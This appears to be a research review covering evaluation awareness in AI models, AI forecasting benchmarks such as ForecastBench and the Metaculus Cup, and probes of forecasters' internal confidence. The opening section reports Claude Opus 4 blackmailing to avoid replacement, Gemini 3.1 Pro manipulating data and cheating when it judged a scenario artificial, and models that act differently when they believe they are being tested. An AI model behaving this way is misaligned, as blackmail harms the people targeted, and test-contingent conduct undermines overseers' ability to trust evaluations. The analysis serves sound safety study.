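The verdict is a very informative predictor for an observer who can read the reasoning, but that doesn't necessarily mean it caused the behaviour. All 500 runs used the same set-up, so they differed mainly in the text the model happened to sample. If the model had stated its verdict before any reasoning, the verdict would in effect have been assigned at random, and the gap in blackmail rates would measure its effect. But the model reasoned first, and that reasoning could have influenced both the verdict and the behaviour. In one run, the model might dwell on how conveniently the affair had turned up, which could lead it both to conclude that it was being tested and to leave the affair alone. In another,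 it might take the threat of replacement very seriously, which could lead it both to conclude that the situation was real and to resort to blackmail. Writing the verdict into the reasoning and letting the model continue from there would be a better way to measure the verdict's effect. Anthropic also warns that stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the action.

The notice seems to have had a large effect. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it was only threatened with replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the published figures imply an overall rate between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs where the model reached no verdict. Anthropic suggests that the model assumes a scenario is real unless something prompts it to wonder, which would explain part of the drop. But the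 rate was only 55% even in runs where the model concluded that the scenario was real, so having to consider the question may have made it more cautious whatever it concluded.

### Changing the belief

Researchers can better test whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour by changing that belief themselves. The easiest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) compares the effect of doing this with evidence from models' own mentions of a test, using a betting task in which models' values bias their answers. Responses that mentioned a test were somewhat less biased than others, while a note saying that the model was being evaluated reduced the bias greatly. The paper infers that the models had not already been silently assuming a test, because the note would then have given them no new information. This is a fair argument, though such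 a note may also work as a hint to be careful.

The effect of telling a model about its situation depends on exactly what it is told. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to show a marker behaviour tied to evaluation. The marker became more frequent when the model was told that it was in an evaluation, and nearly disappeared when it was told that it was not. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much smaller effect, probably because developers can also test a deployed model.

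Researchers can instead alter the model's internals and leave the prompt unchanged. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) did this with three open reasoning models given harmful requests, some naming plausible websites and others obviously fictitious ones. Before the intervention, the models behaved better when they seemed aware of a test. QwQ-32B, for example, carried out 16% of the requests where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Abdelnabi and Salem think the rates differed because the requests that raised no suspicion were less harmful to begin with.

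The researchers then increased or reduced the models' awareness of being tested, and all three models remarked on it more or less often, as intended. On harmful tasks with fictitious details, greater awareness made the models comply more, the opposite of what the simple comparison would suggest. On tasks with realistic details, the effect differed between models. Reducing awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried out harmful tasks. So the belief that it is being tested can make a model more or less careful, depending on the model and on whether it concludes that someone is judging it or that its actions will have no consequences.

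These interventions may also change more than the belief. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the internal units most associated with remarks about testing and held 5,000 of them at their usual values. Remarks almost disappeared, and QwQ-32B refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in responses that would have contained no remark, and the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half of the drop came from the units' direct contribution to refusing, and a change in unstated awareness might explain much of the rest. An experimenter who saw only that remarks and refusals fell together would probably have attributed the whole drop to the belief.

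A model's character could also affect both its awareness of tests and its behaviour in them. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), strengthening features related to sycophancy in GPT-OSS-20B raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A model that is always working out what the person it is talking to wants might both notice tests more often and behave in whatever way it predicts the tester hopes to see.

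### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Developers often assume that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* cites some evidence for this from Anthropic: Claude Opus misbehaves less when it mentions a test, and more after an intervention that reduces such remarks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro does not show the same pattern.

The researchers ran Gemini in three artificial environments. The first is a version of the blackmail scenario. The second is a set of 40 workplace tasks that create pressure to act unethically, such as one in which a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit but some data are missing. In the third, Gemini has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and can cheat by opening the file that contains it. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which Gemini clearly regarded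 the situation as artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those runs as overall.

The average combines two opposite tendencies. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it took the situation for a safety test or a trap, and more often when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. In some runs it regarded blackmail as the intended solution to a puzzle, like breaking into the target in a hacking contest. Its reasoning was also sometimes confused. In one workplace task it identified "a classic AI ethics test" but manipulated the data anyway, and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

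Google DeepMind acknowledges that none of this is direct evidence of causation. Gemini might favour the unethical option for some other reason and describe the situation to match. The researchers think this unlikely, because a model that wanted to look good would do better to avoid the act than to excuse it in its private reasoning. They chose these environments because Gemini's behaviour in them was striking, so the results don't show how common the pattern is. However, they report seeing it in a wider range of tests and in Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three environments, so there was no variation in their behaviour that a belief could explain.

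### From the belief to a forecast

Gemini's results undermine an assumption developers sometimes make, that misbehaviour in a test is a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use because models behave better when they know they are being tested. Some of Gemini's misbehaviour may occur only when it thinks nothing is at stake. An observer can't tell whether a test overstates or understates misbehaviour in real use without knowing which kind of artificial situation the model believes it is in.

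Even for a model that does behave better in tests, its conduct in real use depends on its false alarms. Let $b$ be the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests, and let $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{real}}$ be its rates of misbehaviour under each belief. If the belief is what makes the difference, its rate in real use is

$$r = b\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{real}}$$

Based on Claude Opus 4's figures, a model that always recognised real situations would blackmail in 55% of comparable cases. If it mistook half of them for tests, as the average scores on real coding sessions suggest some models might, the rate would be about 31%. Neither number is a forecast for actual deployments, because the scenario was contrived and it is unproven that a model's belief about being tested affects whether it blackmails.

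Some parts of this calculation reveal more about a particular model than others. Whether a situation looks like a test depends largely on the text, and an outside reader can judge that too. How a model acts after deciding whether it is being tested differs between Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and an observer learns this by watching the model act rather than by asking what it believes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise reports that open models' ability to detect tests is only weakly related to how their behaviour changes, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model. A model's stated belief about being tested is therefore most useful to someone who already has a record of how that model behaves when it holds that belief, obtained with the same wording and in similar situations.

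## AI forecasts of world events on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup

Researchers can check AI forecasts of elections, prices and wars more thoroughly than almost any other prediction, because thousands of questions resolve each year, nobody knows the answers beforehand, and skilled people forecast the same kinds of events. By mid-2026 the best AI systems had come close to the most accurate human forecasters. Most of these systems put one or more language models inside a scaffold, a program that searches for news, runs the models repeatedly and combines their answers.

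### From a question to a score

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, describes a simple version of this procedure in its *FutureEval spring results*. It ran 65 of its own bots in a tournament in early 2026. The bots shared one prompt but used different models or search tools. One question was whether Anthropic would be a designated "supply chain risk" on 1 May 2026.

The bot first collects news about the question and summarises it. The prompt then gives the model the question, background, the exact criteria for a Yes, the news summary and the date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and how events might lead to a No and to a Yes. It then gives a probability. The bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combined forecast.

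Some of the accuracy comes from a reminder in the prompt that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The status quo answer to a yes-or-no question is usually No, and 67% of such questions in the tournament resolved No.

Suppose the five runs give 50%, 58%, 62%, 65% and 80%, and the bot submits the median, 62%. (These numbers are invented.) If a team of professional forecasters says 70% and the answer is Yes, Metaculus scores the bot against the team by

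$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bot}}}{p_{\text{team}}} = 100\,\ln\frac{0.62}{0.70} \approx -12.1$$

Had the answer been No, the bot would have gained $100\ln(0.38/0.30)\approx 23.6$ points. The answer was Yes.

Many developers also recalibrate their bots' forecasts before submitting them. In Platt scaling, they fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to earlier forecasts and outcomes, and replace each new forecast $p$ with $p'$:

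$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

With $a=0$ and $b=0.7$, a forecast of 90% becomes 82%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. If $b$ is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it improves calibration but not discrimination.

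Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use a more flexible correction. They trained a small language model to read a question and another model's forecast, then produce a distribution of probabilities. It learned from the outcomes of past questions and from how much human forecasters had disagreed about them, so some of the information in the corrected forecast comes from those forecasters. Two distributions can both average 60% while one is much wider, and the width predicted forecasting errors better than the other model's stated confidence did.

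Forecasts also depend on how a scaffold combines evidence. In most systems, a model reads all the collected material and writes one probability. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model judge each item separately, then combines the judgements by Bayes' rule. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and two news articles are each twice as likely to appear if the event is coming. If the articles are independent, the odds double twice, which gives 50%. If both repeat the same report, they should count once, which gives 33%. LEAP therefore groups items from a common source. With the same model and evidence, it did better than the usual method on most measures, so a single forecast doesn't fully reveal what a model could infer from its evidence.

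### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes its design. Every two weeks, forecasters receive 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset" questions that a program generates from statistical series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a coming month. The other half are "market" questions from Metaculus and similar sites, including prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the contract's price serves as a probability. One market question asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties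 by the end of September 2025.

ForecastBench has one leaderboard for models without tools or other aids and another, the tournament leaderboard, that allows any scaffold. A system appears on either one only after 50 days, so that enough of its questions can resolve.

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones. Raw Brier scores would be better for whoever got the easier set, so the organisers subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty. For dataset questions, they use a statistical model to separate the forecaster's contribution to each error from the question's. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

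The leaderboard then converts the result into a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced in early 2026. If $b_i$ is the squared error on question $i$, $d_i$ its difficulty and $C$ the average difficulty of all questions of that type, the index is

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{\overline{b_i-d_i}+C}\right)$$

where the bar denotes an average. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50% scores about 50. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis published under a pseudonym, works through the calculation for the superforecasters. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. In August 2026, $C$ was 0.0769, which gives $100(1-\sqrt{0.0596})\approx75.6$.

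The same forecasts had scored 80.3 in April. The superforecasters' index fell only because newly resolved questions had raised the average difficulty. Comparing scores from different months is therefore misleading, even for the same forecaster.

### The parity claim of July 2026

In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, and the best model scored 0.101. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

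For each leading system, the Institute tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. So if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

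AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. Forecasters can do well on such questions by looking up data and working out base rates, which helps explain the result. On market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters. Dominus gives the August scores as 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

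A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, since almost any two would be statistically indistinguishable on only ten questions. To show equality, one would have to choose a margin too small to matter and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside it. Dominus estimates Cassi's score relative to the market at −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' at −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016), where lower is better. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to about 0.020 in the superforecasters', which is as large as the superforecasters' overall lead in October 2025.

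The Institute says its results are more consistent with AI matching human forecasters than with AI beating them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes a stronger claim, that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main points are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, also resemble dataset questions. The Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn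 2026.

### What the market price contributes

A forecaster on the tournament leaderboard is given the market price from ten days before the deadline, and some models repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Because prices are accurate, copying them earns a good score but reveals almost nothing about the model's own judgement.

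Dominus calculated what copying is worth:

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Organisers' own models, price not shown | 51.5 |
| Organisers' own models, price shown | 68.1 |
| The price shown in the prompt, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The newer price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The organisers' own models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown it, as the superforecasters were, they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

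Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and harder to beat, so the test is somewhat stricter than described. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the market when tested individually. Testing them this way is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand.

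Copying alone therefore can't explain Cassi's score, though the system may still start from the price and adjust it. The *Financial Times* compared a different AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and the AI's explanation was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

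Metaculus's FutureEval avoids the problem of a two-year-old human baseline. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions on events between January and May. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus used the remaining questions to pick the ten best bots, so a bot couldn't join the team through luck on the questions that counted. It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts by the logarithmic score described above:

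| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. A score of −1.3 means about 1% less, with an interval from 5% less to 2% more. This is better evidence of near-parity than a high p-value alone, because the interval rules out a gap as large as those of 2025. Metaculus still warns against calling the result a tie. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice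 questions and better on numerical ones, though each group of questions was small.

In the individual ranking, however, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The professionals could read each other's forecasts and comments, so each forecast may already have included much of what the group knew. The bots forecast separately, so combining their forecasts could cancel more of their errors. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots beyond ten made the team worse.

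### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open seasonal contest with about fifty questions. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 edition, which ended on 5 September, the Hindustan Times reported. No AI had won before. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot about a 15% chance of winning that edition, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

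With so few questions, luck strongly affects the ranking. An AI from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third in the spring but didn't reach the top five in the summer. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Entrants also earned more points the longer their forecasts stayed close to the truth, which favours a program that can check the news on every question around the clock. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head tests.

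Forecasting companies also cite their trading profits. One of Preseen's developers says he turned \$35 into nearly \$2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and FutureSearch reports a gain of 6% since June on a portfolio of \$100,000. These are the firms' own claims, and traders who lost money have less reason to talk to journalists. Even if accurate, the profits don't measure general forecasting skill, because a bot can search hundreds of neglected markets for mistakes faster than people can. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the result because his AI had already taken the easy money.

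### Where forecasts are overconfident

A system can rank well against people while its underlying model is poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 Kalshi questions and found every model overconfident. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B scored about 0.35, and the published figures imply about 0.43 for GPT-5.2. These three models picked the right side about two-thirds of the time, but they were so confident in their wrong answers that they scored worse than 0.25.

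The paper concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but it bases this on a comparison between different models. Metaculus tested each of eight models with more and with less reasoning, using the same prompt. All eight scored better with more reasoning. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 8.6 points with more and 6.5 with less. Metaculus's scoring rule penalizes confident errors severely, so serious harm to calibration should have shown up in these results. However, Metaculus's bots had current news and combined five forecasts, which may have reduced the overconfidence.

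There is less evidence on how calibration varies by topic. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics when given no news, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger errors on entertainment and technology. Because both the models and the topics differ, this is weak evidence about which topics are hard for any one model.

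Almost nothing is known about how the time horizon affects the accuracy of AI forecasts. FutureEval's questions resolved within months, and the Cup lasts about four months. ForecastBench includes longer questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but most of them can't affect a score yet. Astral Codex Ten had FutureSearch's system estimate the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The system read 212 sources in five minutes and answered 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and habits of reasoning, and nobody can score them until 2040. Success on ordinary questions also may not carry over to forecasts of AI progress or to conditional forecasts.

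### Leaked answers and linked questions

Testing a model on past events, or backtesting, is much quicker than waiting for new ones because developers can give the model old news, check its forecast at once, change the instructions and try again. But the outcome can leak into the test. It may be in the model's training data, since published training cutoffs are not always accurate and later finetuning can add newer facts. A search tool may also return a page updated after the event. Instructions to disregard this information don't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to ignore the outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that had no information about it.

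A small leak can matter when two forecasters' scores are close. The same review describes a backtest in which an AI system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111. Leaked answers to 3% of the questions would be enough to lower a score of 0.111 to 0.108. The researchers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of search results, but the share of questions affected could be higher because a system reads many results for each question.

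In another backtest, on 177 Metaculus questions, a model scored 0.0934 against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The model beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which the researchers didn't apply to the crowd's forecasts, and the result did not hold up on other questions.

Live tests avoid leaks but still have a problem with linked questions. One surprise, such as a war that raises oil prices, can decide several questions at once, so 99 questions contain less evidence than 99 independent ones. If the scores on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the effective number of questions is

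$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The true correlation between questions is unknown, but if it were only 0.02, the 99 questions would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones. The interval for the spring comparison would then widen from [−4.9, 2.4] to about [−7.5, 5]. Metaculus gives linked questions less weight in its bot rankings, but it weighted all 99 questions equally in the comparison with professionals.

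### Model and scaffold

A forecasting score reflects the whole system, including the model, its scaffold and its tools. Metaculus comes closest to isolating the model's contribution by running different models with the same prompt, and their scores differ considerably. Scaffolds also make a large difference. In autumn 2025 the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold raised scores by roughly as much as six to twelve months of model progress. In one live test, removing the search tool made a system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

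The forecasts also seem to be weak evidence of what is distinctive about a model. The developer of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included Grok in the bot's set of models because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others'. This would be of little use unless the other models tended to make the same errors. When models with the same news make the same mistakes, each model's forecast mostly reflects the news and a way of reasoning that it shares with the rest.

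The accuracy of a submitted forecast can also mislead someone who wants to predict what the model will do, because the submitted forecast can be the median of five runs after a statistical correction. When a model acts on its own forecast, it uses the probability it reached in the current conversation. An observer therefore needs that uncorrected probability, even if it is badly calibrated.

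## Reading a forecaster's confidence from its internal activations

A model's activations may contain information about a forecast that its stated probability leaves out. Sarfati and colleagues looked for this information by training probes on the activations to estimate whether a forecast would prove correct. They then used similar probes to check the model's written reasoning. The study comes from Goodfire, which develops tools for examining models' internals, so its authors have a commercial interest in showing that activations are informative. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors reviewed the results.

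### The forecaster and its questions

The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis finetuned for forecasting. Its questions came from OpenForesight, a public dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues built in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). One language model wrote questions about events in news articles, and a second discarded unclear questions and rewrote passages that gave away the answer. About 248,000 articles yielded 52,183 training questions. The 302 test questions cover May to August 2025 and come from different news outlets than the training questions.

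One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model was given no list of options, so it had to name someone and state the probability that it was right. Most prompts included news passages, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The prompt also explained the Brier score and instructed the model to maximise its reward under that rule. Even so, the model's average stated confidence was about 50%, while only about 37% of its answers were right.

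The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news passages it received mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

### Calibration and discrimination

A probe turns the activations in one layer into a score $z$, and then into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Sarfati and colleagues trained each probe on forecasts whose outcomes they knew. If the probe gave a forecast probability $p$ of being right, the penalty was $-\ln p$ when the forecast was right and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it was wrong. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probe's probabilities match how often the forecasts are right, so the training directly rewards calibration. The training doesn't change the forecaster.

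The researchers tried all 36 layers, seven points in the reasoning and three ways of combining activations across tokens. They chose to read layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. They then trained probes on two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, without finetuning the models for forecasting.

| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
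| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

For the Eternis model, the probe improved calibration but not discrimination. The model's stated confidence was roughly accurate below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts it made with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time.

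The two GLM models were much more overconfident, and their probes also ranked forecasts better than their stated confidence did. For GLM-4.7-Flash, this advantage is uncertain because the model often drafted its answer during its reasoning, where the probe could detect it. On the 423 forecasts that had no such draft and had a usable stated confidence, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111. GLM-4.5-Air sometimes stated a probability partway through its reasoning, but with those cases removed, its probe still had an advantage of 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149).

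The Eternis probe did less well on questions from unfamiliar sources. Its ECE rose to 0.064 on Sky Sports questions and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, the latter three times its ECE on the original test. It was still better calibrated than stated confidence, which had ECEs of 0.089 and 0.178. The probe's original ECE may also be slightly understated, because the researchers explain their choice of probe by results on the test questions.

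### A hidden belief or a correction learned from outcomes

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model contains a well-calibrated estimate but distorts it when stating a probability. They describe its overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge.

The result for the Eternis model has a simpler explanation. The probe was trained on thousands of resolved forecasts, while the researchers didn't adjust the stated probabilities. The ranking from those probabilities was already as good as the probe's, and the same outcomes could have been used to recalibrate them, for example by Platt scaling, without looking inside the model. The forecasting experiments don't compare the probe with recalibrated probabilities.

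The researchers did include it in a separate experiment on competition mathematics. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, a corrected version of that confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared probes with four confidence measures taken from models' outputs. After Platt scaling, the output measures had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.037, generally lower than the probes', but a probe had the best Brier score by a small margin.

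The evidence that models have information they don't report is better for factual questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on trivia questions and tested it on three other question sets. On one of these, the probe for Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.529 and 0.81 for the model's stated confidence. Recalibrating the stated confidence could not have closed the gap in AUROC. The researchers then replaced the confidence figures in the model's own answers with the probe's estimates and finetuned a base model from the same family on the edited answers. On unfamiliar question sets, the new model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model's, and it also outperformed ordinary recalibration.

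Even this probe was much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than at identifying which of its answers were right. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked them with an AUROC of only 0.65. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common answer.

The forecasting probe probably has the same limitation. A probe that reads the Eternis model's activations before the reasoning begins must give all ten forecasts on a question the same score, because the activations are identical at that point. Such probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the later probe's correct rankings may reflect differences in difficulty between questions. Reasoning may still add something, because *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes were better calibrated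 when they read activations after a model had solved a problem than before.

If the probe mainly measures how hard a question is, another model's activations might work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so the researchers also looked only at questions where one was right and the other wrong. On those, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. This is consistent with models having modest privileged access to what they can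 recall.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage with larger models. After finetuning on records of right and wrong answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's successes better than Llama did.

Nobody has yet reported this comparison for the Eternis forecaster, which would require training a probe on a second model's activations for the same forecasts. The forecaster's accuracy depends so much on the news in the prompt that another model, or a careful person, could probably read the same passages and recognise many of the questions it has little chance of getting right. So far, the result is evidence that the forecaster's activations can predict its success, but not that they contain information an outside reader would miss.

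### News that the reasoning leaves out

A forecaster's chain of thought would be more useful to a reader if it showed which evidence had changed the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether it does by making 1,303 removals of single news articles from the prompts for 354 questions. They averaged the stated probability over three forecasts with the article and three without it, then measured how much the wording of the reasoning had changed beyond the variation between forecasts from the same prompt.

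The two kinds of change had a rank correlation of only 0.215. In 460 cases, removing the article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance.

This suggests that a reader can't rely on the reasoning to identify the influential articles, but the figure of 23% is uncertain. Some of the shifts in probability may be chance. If, for illustration, a model's stated probability had a standard deviation of ten points between runs on the same prompt, two averages of three runs would differ by more than five points about 54% of the time even if the prompt stayed the same, and there would be no reason to expect the reasoning to change. Comparing wording is also a crude way to compare arguments, since changing one sentence in a long text can reverse its conclusion.

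The second test added one plausible but misleading article to each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet wrote the articles and judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned them.

| Response to the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Forecast followed it and the reasoning cited it | 81.2% |
| Reasoning mentioned it but the forecast resisted it | 14.7% |
| Forecast followed it and the reasoning never mentioned it | 2.5% |

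Here the model's reasoning mostly identified its sources. But its forecasts were easy to skew, and the researchers say it treated any plausible article as strong evidence, regardless of quality.

The 23% and 2.5% figures measure different things. In the second test, an article counted as cited if any of three forecasts mentioned it, which makes omissions look rarer. Mentioning an article is also a much lower standard than explaining how far it moved the forecast. The reasoning in the first test might have cited every article without showing which one mattered.

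### Why a moving probe is not a lie detector

Sarfati and colleagues next checked whether a probe in layer 20 detected the changes that the reasoning did not mention. They compared the probe's estimate before and after each removal or insertion, for 1,792 cases in total. The size of the shift in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the shift in the stated probability, and the two shifts were in the same direction in 84% of cases.

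In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the probe and the forecast still moved in the same direction 78.5% of the time. The probe shifted by an average of 6.5 percentage points in these cases, compared with 8.8 points in cases where the forecast had moved by a similar amount and the reasoning had also changed.

The researchers call the probe a "lie detector" on this basis, but the name is too strong. The probe and the stated probability both estimate whether the answer is right, and both depend on the prompt. If an article makes an answer look more likely, both should rise, whether or not the reasoning discusses that article. A model may also leave out an influence without lying, because it may have no internal representation of which article changed its forecast.

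The researchers detected the change in these cases by running the model on both versions of the prompt and comparing the stated probabilities, not by using the probe. Any auditor could do the same without access to activations. The probe would be more useful if it could flag an undisclosed influence from a single run, which this experiment didn't test. To test for lying, researchers could ask the model whether a particular article affected its forecast, check the answer by removing the article, and see whether a probe distinguishes deliberate false denials from honest mistakes.

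### Answering without reasoning

If the reasoning often fails to reflect what influenced a forecast, the model may have reached its answer before it began to reason. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster by starting its response with an empty reasoning section, so it had to give an answer and a probability immediately. For each question, they compared ten of these forced forecasts with ten ordinary ones.

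The forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from Al Jazeera. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions, and by less on the other two sets. Stated confidence hardly changed either, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between each question's average confidence with reasoning and without it.

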